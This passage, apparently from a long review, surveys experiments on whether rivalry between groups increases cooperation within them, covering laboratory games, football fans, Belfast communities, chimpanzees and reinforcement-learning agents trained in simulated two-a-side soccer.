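In those two games the pool is productive, so extra cooperation makes the players richer overall. In other experiments, groups compete for a prize by spending money that nobody gets back. Suppose each member of the winning group receives 100, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the two groups' total spending. If the groups spend *X* and *Y*, one more unit raises the first group's chance by *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)². A selfish member of that group keeps spending until their expected gain from another unit, 100*Y*/(*X* + *Y*)², falls to its cost of 1. With two equal groups, that happens when each group has spent 25. Group size doesn't matter, because each member counts only their own prize.

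If the four members of a group valued one another's prizes as much as their own, the group would spend 100, or 25 each. If both groups did this, each would still win half of the time, and a player would expect to end up with 25. Players would expect about 44 if everyone were selfish, because free riding reduces wasteful spending, and 50 if nobody spent anything.

*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared contests between individuals with contests between groups. In theory, spending should not have depended on group size or on whether members could punish each other. Individuals spent more than the theory predicted, and groups spent substantially more than individuals. Groups spent even more when members could punish each other, so punishment, which helps to sustain cooperation in public goods games, increased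 waste in these contests.

Since individuals also overspent, some of the excess did not come from group loyalty. The extra spending by groups is better evidence of loyalty because group members, unlike individuals, can leave the spending to others. But it could also come from a wish to hurt the rivals, so Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) used a prisoner's dilemma to measure players' generosity separately. They concluded that parochial altruism drove the conflicts.

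A contest can also affect how people behave after it ends. In the experiment in *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (2014), some pairs of groups had competed with each other in a contest, some had competed with a different group, and others had no history of conflict. All of them then played a public goods game that allowed cooperation both within and between groups. Earlier conflict raised cooperation within groups and lowered it between groups. The contest no longer paid anything by then, so its incentives can't directly explain the rise. Players may have become more loyal to their group, or they may have learned during the contest that their teammates were willing to contribute.

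### Comparison without a conflict of interest

An experimenter can tell players how another group is doing without changing their payoffs. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, did this with 216 students at a German university. Each student had 12 tokens per round and stayed in the same group for 20 rounds. Some groups had four members and a return of 0.4 per contributed token, as in the token example. Others had three members and a return of 0.7. After each round, every player learned the average contribution in their own group. In one condition, they also learned the average contribution in another group, which did not affect their earnings.

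| Group | Feedback | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Own group only | 4.47 | 3.49 |
| Three members | Both groups | 5.49 | 5.56 |
| Four members | Own group only | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| Four members | Both groups | 4.97 | 3.17 |

Players who saw another group's average contributed about 40 percent more overall. The difference was not significant in the first round, before anyone had seen any figures, so most of it came from how players reacted to the feedback. People who had given more than their teammates cut back, as usual in these games. But players also raised their next contribution by about 0.28 tokens for every token by which their group's average trailed the other group's, and lowered it by only about 0.15 for every token by which it led. A gap between two groups therefore raised contributions in the trailing group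 more than it lowered them in the leading group, which slowed the usual decline.

Money can't explain this, because a contribution earned the same in both conditions. Böhm and Rockenbach concluded that players wanted their group to be ahead, in line with social identity theory, which holds that people want their own group to compare well with others. But players could also have taken the other group's average as a sign of how much strangers in the same position considered reasonable. Someone who copied that figure would give more when behind and less when ahead, which is what players did. A player who only wanted to win would have had no reason to give less when ahead, except to save money once the lead looked safe.

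Other experiments have found weaker effects of comparison. In the first half of Cárdenas and Mantilla's experiment, players saw their group's rank after every round but earned nothing from it. They contributed only 3.4 of 10 tokens on average, and contributions fell from 4.5 in the first round to 2.4 in the tenth, as they do in games with no ranking. The experiment had no control condition without a ranking. Players also saw how their own earnings ranked among everyone in the session, and those who ranked low tended to cut their contributions, which may have hidden some of the effect of the group ranking. An earlier experiment by Tan and Bolle found that feedback alone raised contributions only when people met once.

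### Eliminating the losing group

In Darwin's version of group competition, the losing groups are eliminated. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory test of a mild form of this with 168 students in Valencia. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, with 50 units per player per round and a return of 0.5 per contributed unit. In one condition, players knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of groups would drop out before a second ten rounds. Members of those groups would sit at their computers and collect 50 units a round while the other groups kept playing.

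The threat raised average contributions to 92 percent of players' money, compared with 35 percent in ordinary games. In one control condition, no group dropped out, but players knew they would learn after the tenth round whether their group was in the top two-thirds or the bottom third. They contributed 42 percent, which was not significantly more than in the ordinary games. This result may differ from Böhm and Rockenbach's because their players could respond to the other group after each of 20 rounds, while Eckel and colleagues' players learned their rank only once.

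In another control condition, the lowest-earning third of individuals dropped out, regardless of group. Players contributed 36 percent, so a threat of elimination does not raise contributions by itself. But this condition rewards free riding, because a player who contributes earns less than their teammates and is more likely to drop out. It therefore doesn't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of a threat to the whole group. That would require a condition in which a group drops out unless it reaches a fixed total, which is missing.

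Eckel and colleagues point out that standard economic theory predicts no contributions in any of their conditions. If everyone expects free riding in the second half, players gain nothing from their group's survival. But players may not have expected that. The surviving groups contributed 62 percent on average in the second half, which gave their members about 81 units a round instead of 50, or 310 more over ten rounds. A player who contributed everything in the first half gave up 250 units. Someone who expected a cooperative second half and thought the group's survival depended on their contribution could have had a selfish reason to contribute everything. Eckel and colleagues did not ask players what they expected, so the size of this incentive is unknown.

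Once the threat had passed, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85 percent at the start of the second half to 28 percent at the end. By the last round they were not significantly different from those in any other condition. This is evidence against a lasting change in loyalty, at least among strangers over an hour or so. Egas, Kats and colleagues also eliminated the weakest groups in *Human cooperation by lethal group competition*, and found that cooperation lasted under those conditions. They thought that rivalry had faded in earlier experiments because groups were competing for luxuries rather than survival.

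### A tournament with no prize

In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen tested whether people respond to a contest that pays nothing. In Nice, 94 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 32 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 0.75 chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, the computer formed new pairs, and play continued this way for 50 minutes.

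The 46 participants in the control condition played the game without teams. The other 48 played in teams of two, each matched against another team, and the team with more points won. After each game they learned whether they had won, lost or tied, and they knew that winning earned no money. A pair scores the most points when both players cooperate, so cooperating helps a team to win.

Players in the tournament cooperated in 54.9 percent of first rounds, compared with 38.7 percent in the control condition (*p* = 0.033). Stringhi and colleagues put most weight on first rounds because later choices depend on what the partner has already done. The first-round gap was small and not significant at the start of the session. By the last quarter of play, the rates were 57.4 percent with the tournament and 35.7 percent without, mostly because cooperation had declined in the control condition. Over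 all rounds, cooperation was 36.2 percent with the tournament and 31.4 percent without, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.157). In the last quarter, the rates were 39.1 and 29.3 percent, a significant difference (*p* = 0.027).

Stringhi and colleagues then estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices late in the session. Always Defect was the most common in the control condition, at an estimated 38 percent of players, but fell to 23 percent in the tournament. The share who began by defecting and then copied their partner's last move fell from 34 to 20 percent. Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the game, rose from 6 to 19 percent. The tournament therefore led more people to open by cooperating, but it did not make them more forgiving, since many of them played Grim.

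The payoffs show why a small influence could have a large effect on cooperation in this game. A game lasts four rounds on average. Against a Grim partner, a player who cooperates throughout can expect 128 points, and one who always defects can expect 125 (50 in the first round and 75 afterwards). Against a partner who always defects, a Grim player can expect 87 points and a constant defector 100. Choosing Grim over Always Defect therefore gains 3 points if the partner is also playing Grim and loses 13 if the partner always defects, so Grim is the better choice only for a player who is more than 81 percent sure that the partner will cooperate.

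Suppose that players enjoy winning as much as 20 extra points, and that two cooperators are 50 percentage points more likely to win than a pair whose cooperation breaks down. Cooperating with a Grim partner then gains another 10 points, for a total of 13. If the tournament makes no difference when the partner always defects, a player needs to be only 50 percent sure that the partner is playing Grim. Stringhi and colleagues' model has the same logic. As in Efferson and colleagues' simulations, competition shifts repeated play towards cooperation.

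The model fits the results, but Stringhi and colleagues did not measure whether people enjoyed winning, and they say that group identity or the way the game was presented could have had the same effect. The evidence is also fairly thin, because each condition had only three sessions and people kept changing partners within their session, so one stubborn defector could influence many others.

### A rival or just a target

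To win a contest, a group must contribute more than a threshold set by the other group's contributions. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, tested whether people respond to the rival group or to the threshold. They ran four studies with 2,828 online participants, each of whom made a single decision. Each player was in a group of ten and received 30 units, worth one cent each. The experimenters doubled contributions and shared them equally among the group.

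In the competition condition, each member of the group that contributed more than its rival received 10 extra units, and the rival received none. In a second condition, a group won the prize by contributing more than another group had given earlier, which cost that other group nothing. The last three studies added a control that the experiments above lack, a condition with no other group, in which the target was a random number. The table gives the average percentage of their money that people contributed.

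| Study | No prize | Beat a rival group | Beat another group's earlier total | Pass a random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 65 | 70 | – |
| 2 | 54 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| 3 | 59 | 74 | 69 | 72 |
| 4 | 58 | 71 | 72 | 72 |

In the third study, Jordan and colleagues told the people with no prize what groups typically contribute, to check that a suggested figure alone did not raise contributions. In the fourth, they replaced the prize money with the label "gold-star contributor". In every study, a target with a prize raised contributions by a similar amount whether or not there was a rival. The four studies combined gave Jordan and colleagues an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra effect of about five percentage points from rivalry, and they found none.

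They attribute the increase to the prize, which makes contributing partly self-interested, but this incentive is too small to be the whole explanation. Each contributed unit returned only 0.2 to its owner. People with a target contributed about 15 percentage points more, or 4.5 units, at a net cost of 3.6 units each. To break even, each person's extra contribution would have had to raise the group's chance of winning 10 units by 36 percentage points, which is hardly plausible in a group of ten. A player who also cared about the other nine members' prizes would have had a much stronger reason to contribute. The gold star, which had no monetary value, worked about as well as the money. People seem to have been willing to pay for a shared success even without a rival to defeat.

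In a commentary with the same title, *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, Majolo and Romero (2018) replied that competition in nature always has a threshold, because a competitor has to outperform its opponent. They argued that separating competition from thresholds in a laboratory reveals little about how cooperation evolved. They are probably right that our ancestors could not have fought without facing a threshold. But the objection doesn't affect the question of what causes the behavior, and a game designer can easily give people or learning agents a target without a rival.

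Rivalry might have mattered more if Jordan and colleagues' participants had belonged to real groups. In *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation*, Belinchón, Polo and colleagues (2024) tested 246 young men in Chile, in groups of six whose members already knew each other where possible. A group earned a bonus if its members contributed at least 18,000 of their combined 30,000 pesos. Some groups believed they also had to reach this total before a team from another university, but that team did not exist. In the first round, men in these groups gave about 3,640 pesos each, and men with only the target gave about 3,300.

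The difference, about seven percentage points of each man's money, may reflect loyalty, but the men with a rival also had a harder target because they had to be quick as well as generous. Belinchón and colleagues rigged the first-round results, telling some groups they had succeeded and others they had failed. The men who raised their contributions most in the second round were those who had no rival and had been told they failed.

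Belinchón and colleagues studied only men because of the "male warrior hypothesis", the idea that men in particular evolved to cooperate when groups fight. In the public goods game in *Between-group competition elicits within-group cooperation in children*, however, a child's sex made no difference to cooperation.

### How much the evidence adds up to

There seems to be no meta-analysis of the effect of rivalry on contributions. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), the largest synthesis of social dilemma experiments, covers 2,340 studies and nearly 230,000 participants. Cooperation rose most when people could communicate and when they could reward or punish one another. The synthesis does not single out rivalry between groups as an influence. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis of favoritism rather than rivalry, found a small to medium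 tendency to favor the in-group.

Without such a synthesis, it's risky to rely on the result of any one design. *Competition and moral behavior* randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 experiments, designed by independent teams, on whether competition makes people behave less morally. The average effect on moral behavior was small and negative, but the results varied between designs much more than chance would produce. The designs of experiments on rival groups differ at least as much, from a single decision over 30 cents to 50 minutes of repeated play. Payoffs that depend on winning have large, consistent effects. Comparison and winning for its own sake have smaller effects, which vary with how often people get feedback and how long they play.

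### What players could do to the other group

Several of these experiments can't show how people treat outsiders. Böhm and Rockenbach's players could not change the other group's earnings, and neither could Stringhi and colleagues' teams, so parochial and generous players would look the same. In Puurtinen and Mappes's game, and in contests, players could help their group only by harming the other one. Players in Eckel and colleagues' experiment could harm another group only by contributing more and so pushing it into the bottom third. Experiments designed to study hostility let players pay to hurt rivals without helping teammates, but none of these games did.

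Jordan and colleagues asked people how happy they would be if a member of the other group won or lost money in a later study. On average, people were happier about a win than a loss in every condition, but the gap was 0.07 after competing with a rival, compared with 0.17 after a game with no prize and about 0.14 after the two games with a target but no rival. Competition was the only condition that reduced goodwill towards outsiders, even though it raised contributions no more than the others did.

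## How people in rival groups treat the other side

Most of the laboratory games described so far can't show whether people who make sacrifices for their own group also disregard or dislike outsiders. Other games let players help their group without harming its rivals. Researchers have also tested people who already belong to rival groups, including football fans, supporters of political parties and communities with a history of violence.

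### Helping one's group by harming another

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, which Gary Bornstein introduced in 1992, each member of a group decides whether to contribute tokens, which benefits their group and harms a rival group. Suppose two groups of three play, and a token is worth 2 to its owner if kept. A contributed token gives 1 to each member of the owner's group, including the owner, and takes 1 from each member of the other group. The contributor therefore loses 1 overall. If all six players contribute everything, the gains and losses cancel and everyone ends up with nothing.

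A purely selfish player keeps every token, so a contribution shows that the player cares about somebody else's payoff, but not whose. If a player weighs teammates' payoffs by α and outsiders' by γ, contributing a token is worth −1 + 2α − 3γ to that player. A player who cares about teammates and ignores the rivals (α = 0.6, γ = 0) gains 0.2 from contributing, and so does one who ignores teammates and dislikes the rivals (α = 0, γ = −0.4). Keeping tokens is also ambiguous, since the player may be selfish or unwilling to harm the other group.

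Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, cite experiments in which people contributed considerably more in this game than in an equivalent one where contributions hurt nobody. The players may have contributed more because having a rival made them more generous to their teammates, or because they enjoyed the rivals' losses.

### A way to help without harming

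In *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) removed the ambiguity by adding a second pool. A token in this peaceful pool costs the contributor and benefits teammates as much as a token in the harmful pool, but does not affect the other group. With the numbers above, a token is worth −1 + 2α to the contributor in the peaceful pool and −1 + 2α − 3γ in the harmful one. Only someone with a negative γ, who wants the rivals to lose money, prefers the harmful pool.

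When the harmful pool was the only one, players contributed about 30 percent to it. When they could choose between pools, they put about 6 percent into the harmful one, and total contributions rose. Weisel and Böhm report a similar result from groups that played repeatedly, even when the players had first spent several rounds with only the harmful pool. Most of the people who had harmed the other group were apparently trying to help their own.

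Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, pointed out that a player who is indifferent to the rivals has no reason to prefer either pool and might split contributions evenly. An even split therefore suggests disregard for the out-group, while giving more to the harmful pool suggests hostility and giving more to the peaceful pool suggests some goodwill. Böhm applied this rule to an experiment by De Dreu and colleagues, in which people gave more to the harmful pool after a task that taxed their self-control. Because the peaceful pool still received more than the harmful one, Böhm concluded that tired players had less goodwill towards the other group but were not hostile to it. He proposed calling help for the in-group "weak parochial altruism" when it is combined with a lack of goodwill to outsiders, and "strong parochial altruism" when it is combined with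 hostility. However, contributions could also be split evenly on average in a group where some people hate the rivals and others wish them well.

### Fans and party supporters

Halevy and colleagues sorted strangers into groups, so the players had no reason to dislike one another. Weisel and Böhm ran both games online with 395 fans of four German football clubs and 1,550 students who supported political parties. Each player had two teammates who supported the same club or party. Their three opponents supported that club or party too, a mild rival, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for a fan of Borussia Dortmund.

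Among the fans, 58 percent contributed when they had only the harmful pool, and 83 percent contributed when they had a choice of pools. For students the figures were 36 and 68 percent. Players were assigned to games at random, so many people must have been willing to pay to help their group but not at the other group's expense. When fans could choose between the harmful and the peaceful pool, 56 percent chose the peaceful one and 23 percent the harmful one. The 23 percent is far higher than the rate among strangers in the laboratory, but dislike of the rival doesn't seem to explain it, because the degree of enmity between the clubs made no difference, even though some fans were playing against supporters of their own club.

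Enmity had a much larger effect on whether people helped the other group. Weisel and Böhm designed another version of the game with two pools. One benefits only the contributor's group, while the second benefits that group equally and also benefits the other group at no extra cost. Overall, 35 percent of fans chose the pool that left the other group out, but 60 percent did so against a bitter rival.

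The strongest reactions came from students facing supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that voters of the mainstream parties regarded as morally opposed to them. In the game with a harmful pool, those who contributed split about evenly between harming NPD supporters and leaving them alone. Weisel and Böhm took this as a sign of people's reluctance to do active harm, though by Böhm's later rule, indifferent people would also split evenly. In the helping game, 85 percent of contributors refused to help NPD supporters even though helping was free. Indifference can't explain this, because about half of indifferent contributors should have helped.

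People seem more willing to withhold a benefit from a rival than to inflict a loss, even though the rival ends up behind either way. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (2015) reports that people who could help the other group became less inclined to harm it.

None of these games included a neutral party, so it is hard to say whether players treated rivals worse than they would treat anyone else outside the group. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* (2019) added one. Members of two opposed political groups, the Reds and the Yellows, gave most to their own side, less to neutral people and significantly less again to their opponents. People in groups made up by the experimenters also favoured their own side, but treated the other group no worse than neutral people. Discrimination against the other group therefore appeared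 only where the groups had a real conflict.

### Harming others without need

Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, found much more aggression than Halevy and colleagues did, also among strangers in a laboratory. Their 144 participants in Lausanne played a public goods game in groups of three for six rounds, with 30 tokens each per round. A third of the groups played the ordinary game, a third could attack a victim group, and a third were the victims, who played the ordinary game and could not retaliate or protect themselves.

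Potential attackers could keep their tokens or put them into three projects. Project A was the ordinary public good, in which the experimenter doubled each token and the group shared the result. Project B paid the group the same amount, but the extra token came from the victims. Project C destroyed each token along with one of the victims' tokens, so it benefited nobody. On average, they put about 9 tokens a round into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Of the 48 potential attackers, 33 contributed to B at some point and 18 contributed to C.

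Some players may not have cared where the extra money came from, so Cacault and colleagues asked the players afterwards why they had chosen each project. Of those who used B, 12 said they wanted to harm the other group while benefiting their own, and 5 said they only wanted to harm the other group. Only 3 said they were indifferent between A and B. Of the 18 who used C, 11 said they wanted to do harm. People may give tidier reasons afterwards than they had at the time, but these reasons are unflattering, so the players probably did not invent them to look good.

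Cacault and colleagues suggest that players in Halevy's game held back because they expected retaliation. That explanation fits repeated play better than a single simultaneous choice, where the other group has no chance to respond. Alternatively, six rounds with feedback may have let players see teammates attacking and join in.

The option to attack also had some effect on cooperation within the group. In the ordinary game, contributions averaged 13.3 tokens and fell by about 1.9 tokens a round. Potential attackers put an average of 15 tokens into the two projects that helped their group, and this fell by only about 0.5 a round. Only the difference in trends was significant. Victims' cooperation also held up better than in the ordinary game, however heavily the attackers had hit them in the previous round. Cacault and colleagues interpret this as support for parochial altruism theory. The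 extra cooperation among attackers was small and appeared only in later rounds, but it arose without a contest, since neither group could win anything by outdoing the other.

### Measuring altruism and parochialism separately

Even a game with two pools shows only what a person does in one situation. Böhm and colleagues, whose formula appears above, wanted separate measures of how altruistic and how parochial a person is. Earlier researchers had usually inferred parochialism by comparing how much a person gave to an in-group member and to an outsider. That comparison fails for selfish people, because someone who gives nothing to either recipient appears unbiased even if they despise outsiders.

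Böhm and colleagues measure altruism with six choices about dividing money between oneself and another person. Their parochialism measure uses six similar choices about dividing money between an in-group member and an outsider. The chooser's own payment is the same whatever they choose, so selfishness can't affect the result. Higher scores mean less parochialism, so the measure is easiest to read as a tolerance score.

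The five studies had 1,121 participants in total. If altruism and parochialism went together, altruistic people should have had low tolerance scores. The table gives the correlation between altruism and tolerance in each sample.

| Sample | People | Correlation between altruism and tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| German students of business or engineering | 171, of whom 156 returned | 0.54, and 0.43 two weeks later |
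| Fans of Dortmund or Schalke | 193 | 0.46 |
| US Democrats and Republicans | 425 | 0.54 |
| Nyangatom men in Ethiopia | 111 | −0.01 |
| US adults, various group pairings | 236 | 0.50 for the pairing with most conflict, 0.62 for the one with least |

In the German and American samples, more altruistic people were less parochial, contrary to the idea that the two traits go together. Across all measurements, 43 percent were classed as both prosocial and even-handed towards outsiders. Only 14 percent were prosocial and weakly parochial, meaning they favoured their own group but did not wish to hurt outsiders. Strongly parochial people of any kind made up at most 6 percent. The most common combination roughly matches what Choi and Bowles called a tolerant altruist, a type that stayed in the minority in both of their simulated states.

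Böhm and colleagues conclude that altruism and parochialism are separate preferences, since neither score fully predicts the other. The two may be more closely related than the correlations suggest, because noisy measurements tend to understate how closely traits are related. When the same students were measured two weeks apart, their scores correlated at only 0.66 for altruism and 0.58 for tolerance.

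The two scores predicted different behaviour. The football fans played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with ten tokens worth a euro each. A fan whose altruism score was ten points higher contributed about 0.8 tokens more, and one whose tolerance score was ten points higher contributed about 0.6 fewer. So more altruistic fans did more harm to the rival group, because they could help their own group only by harming the rival. Together, the two scores, age and gender explained only 12 percent of the variation in contributions.

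The American party supporters played the game with two pools. People who scored ten points higher on altruism gave 0.8 more tokens to the peaceful pool and only 0.2 more to the harmful one. More tolerant people gave slightly more to the peaceful pool and slightly less to the harmful one. Altruism thus led mostly to peaceful help when people had that option. In a game without a peaceful pool, altruists would attack outsiders, and an observer might easily mistake this for hostility.

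### Does conflict change how people feel?

Choi and Bowles's model predicts that people who live with conflict become both more altruistic and more parochial. It would be unethical to assign people to a war zone, so Böhm and colleagues used quasi-experiments, which compare people in different conditions that the researcher did not assign.

The Nyangatom are a small-scale society in Ethiopia, near the borders with Kenya and South Sudan, whose men fight with neighbouring groups, mostly over livestock. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 men living near the border with 50 living several days' walk from any hostile group. In the 18 months before the study, the border area had nine raids, which killed 15 people, and the interior area had none. Among the border men, 54 percent had taken part in a raid or battle in the previous six months, compared with 16 percent of the interior men.

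The border men were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom, by 0.4 of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.038), but no more parochial. Across both areas, 100 of the 111 men were classed as weakly parochial towards the hostile group that the researchers had chosen, which leaves little room for a difference between the areas to show up. Two measures can hardly correlate when one barely varies, so this uniformity may also explain why this was the only sample in which altruism and tolerance were uncorrelated. Böhm and colleagues instead count the missing correlation as further evidence that the traits are independent.

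In a second comparison, 236 Americans chose a side in each of five pairings, such as Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, and rated the conflict between the two sides. Each person then completed both measures for the pairing with the most perceived conflict and the one with the least. Tolerance averaged 18.5 in the high-conflict pairing and 21.2 in the low-conflict one, a small but statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03). Altruism towards people's own side was nearly the same in both.

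Böhm and colleagues had not expected parochialism to depend on which outsiders a person faced. In Choi and Bowles's model, parochialism is a fixed trait, so a parochial individual is parochial towards every other group. If real people are tolerant of one group and hostile to another, a test against a single opponent can't show how someone treats outsiders in general.

Altruism and parochialism did not rise together in either comparison. Böhm and colleagues suggest that taking part in conflict affects altruism, while seeing a conflict as intense affects parochialism. Altruism was generally higher in their samples with less exposure to violence, which goes against the prediction that conflict increases altruism everywhere.

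These studies can't establish the direction of causation. Altruistic men may be more willing to join raids or stay in a dangerous border area, so their altruism could be a cause of their exposure to conflict. Border communities may also differ from interior ones in how much neighbours depend on each other, whether or not anyone attacks them. In the American study, disliking a group may have led people to perceive more conflict with it. The pairings also differed in much more than conflict, since people care about abortion and diet for different reasons. Randomly assigning people to face a rival in an experiment avoids these problems, but an hour in a laboratory may be too short to change anyone's preferences.

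### Belfast before, during and after riots

Several studies have found that people who lived through war give or cooperate more. In one, Burundians who had suffered most in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis were more likely to give money to an anonymous member of their community. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, objected that such studies rarely record whether the recipient belongs to the giver's side, and so can't distinguish loyalty to one's own group from general generosity. They worked in Belfast, where Catholics and Protestants have a long history of violence and mostly live in separate neighbourhoods and attend separate schools.

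Silva and Mace paid people £5 to answer a survey on their doorsteps, then offered 466 of them a chance to give some of it away. They chose at random whether the collection box was for a local Catholic primary school, a local Protestant one or the charity Save the Children. About 76 percent gave something to a school of their own religion and 77 percent to the charity, but only 52 percent gave to a school of the other religion. People were no more likely to give to their own side than to a neutral cause, so the gap between in-group and out-group came entirely from giving less often to the other side.

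People with the highest threat scores had an estimated 20 percent chance of giving to the other side's school, compared with 64 percent for those with the lowest. The researchers also dropped more than 800 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented charities with names like CatholicAID and ProtestantAID, and counted how many people posted them. An estimated 30 percent of letters to the other side's charity arrived in the most threatened neighbourhoods, compared with 70 percent in the least threatened ones. Threat made no significant difference to donations or letters to people's own side. Income predicted helpfulness better than conflict did. Silva and Mace acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause, since younger and poorer people may be more likely both to get involved in sectarian violence and to keep £5 rather than donate it.

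In December 2012, the city council voted to fly the Union flag at City Hall on only 18 days a year, and riots followed. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, returned to two of the neighbourhoods during the riots in January 2013, and again that May and June. The timing of the violence did not depend on which residents took part in the study. The researchers ran 49 donation experiments before the riots, 77 during and 102 after, so they could compare the same places at different times.

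Donations of every kind fell during the riots, by an average of about £1 out of £5. Donations to schools on the giver's own side fell most, by £1.23, but that drop was only marginally significant. Afterwards they rose again by about £1. Parochial altruism theory predicts the reverse, that people help their in-group more when tension is high. Silva and Mace suggest that unity may have offered no advantage in a dispute about flags, or that conflict reduces cooperation as poverty does.

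The study is too small to rule out an increase in other conflicts. Each person could give to only one of the three recipients, so the figures for each recipient before the riots come from fewer than 20 people. The study had no comparison neighbourhood without riots. The visits before and after the riots took place in late spring, but the one during them was in January, when people may have had less money after Christmas. Only about 8 percent of the doors the researchers knocked on in 2013 led to a completed survey, and people willing to open the door to a stranger during riots may differ from those who do so in calmer times. In both Belfast studies, people who felt threatened helped the other side less without helping their own side more.

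### Chimpanzees and their neighbours

Researchers studying chimpanzees can create the threat themselves. In *Uniting against a common enemy*, Brooks, Onishi and colleagues (2021) played five captive groups, 29 animals in all, recordings of unfamiliar chimpanzees' long-distance calls and, as a control, crow calls. The groups became more cohesive after hearing the strangers. Because of the control, this is better evidence that a threat causes cohesion than any of the comparisons between human communities. A similar experiment with 43 bonobos, *Increased alertness and moderate ingroup cohesion in bonobos' response to outgroup cues* (2024), found a weaker effect, mainly more grooming. Bonobos are about as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and much more tolerant of their neighbours.

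Wild chimpanzees patrol their borders together and sometimes kill members of other groups. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees at Taï in Ivory Coast travel in larger parties when territorial activity is intense, and that males are less aggressive to one another when they take part in patrols and encounters with other groups. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, found that females in the Ngogo community in Uganda had more young, and more of them survived, after the males killed neighbours and took over territory.

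An animal gives up very little by grooming a companion or staying close to others, so this kind of cohesion isn't the sacrifice that parochial altruism requires. Patrols are riskier, but the males at Ngogo who had the most offspring to protect were the most likely to join them. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* avoids the word "altruism" because there is no evidence that animals in such conflicts sacrifice themselves for the group.

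## Agents trained in games between two teams

Researchers can use learning agents to approximate an experiment that nobody can run on people or chimpanzees, raising them from birth with and without a rival group. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups trained agents in games between two teams, and people still cite their results as evidence that competition produces cooperation. The systems are now mainly of historical interest, since each learned one game from scratch and none used a language model. The agents began by acting at random and learned to pass to teammates, divide up work and defend a shared base, but it is much less clear that the rival team was the reason.

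### Simulated soccer

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used a physics simulation of soccer with two players on each side. Each player has a round body with two fixed arms and can accelerate, turn and jump. It kicks by spinning hard enough for an arm to hit the ball. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Thirty-two agents trained simultaneously but learned independently. The program drew four of them at random for each match, so two agents could be teammates in one match and opponents in the next.

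Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of four signals. Two were a bonus when the agent's team scored and a penalty when it conceded. Beginners score so rarely that they learn little from goals, so Liu and colleagues added two more signals, known as shaping rewards. One rose with the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal, and the other with the player's own speed towards the ball. Only the last depended on what the individual player did, and it rewarded each player for running at the ball even if a teammate was already there.

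Liu and colleagues let the weights change through population-based training, a method that repeatedly overwrites weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Every agent had an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, which went up when its team won and down when it lost. An agent rated *R*ᵢ has an expected score against one rated *R*ⱼ of

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

From time to time the program compared an agent with another drawn at random. If the agent's expected score was below 0.47, a rating deficit of about 21 points, it received a copy of the stronger agent's neural network and about half of its settings, including reward weights. The program then changed a few of the weaker agent's settings at random by about 20 percent. Learning made each agent better at earning the rewards set by its weights, while selection favoured weights that led to wins.

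The agents first learned to run at the ball. Their average speed towards it rose quickly, and teammates crowded around it. Later they chased the ball less, spent more time at least 5 metres apart and kicked the ball upfield. The weight on the chasing reward fell quickly. The weight on conceding a goal fell towards zero but rose again near the end of training, as the agents learned to defend as well as score.

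Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two players on the same team kicked the ball one after the other, and an interception when the next kick came from the other team. By that count, neither became more common during training. But passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as long interceptions, which stayed level. Long passes are harder to make by accident, so they are better evidence of teamwork than the total number of passes.

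In another test, Liu and colleagues gave an agent an obvious reason to pass. The agent had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and its teammate was to the left or right. They tested the same agent after 5 billion and 80 billion training steps, and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds of each of 100 runs.

| Training steps | Teammate's position | Passes | Interceptions |
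|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

Across both positions, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. A run can include both a pass and an interception, or neither, so a row need not add up to 100. The change is large, but it comes from a single agent.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much an agent's choices changed when they replaced part of what it observed with other plausible values. From about 5 billion steps onwards, other players' positions had a growing influence, and the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. Agents were therefore taking their teammates into account, not just kicking the ball far and reaching a teammate by luck.

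### From individual reward to team result

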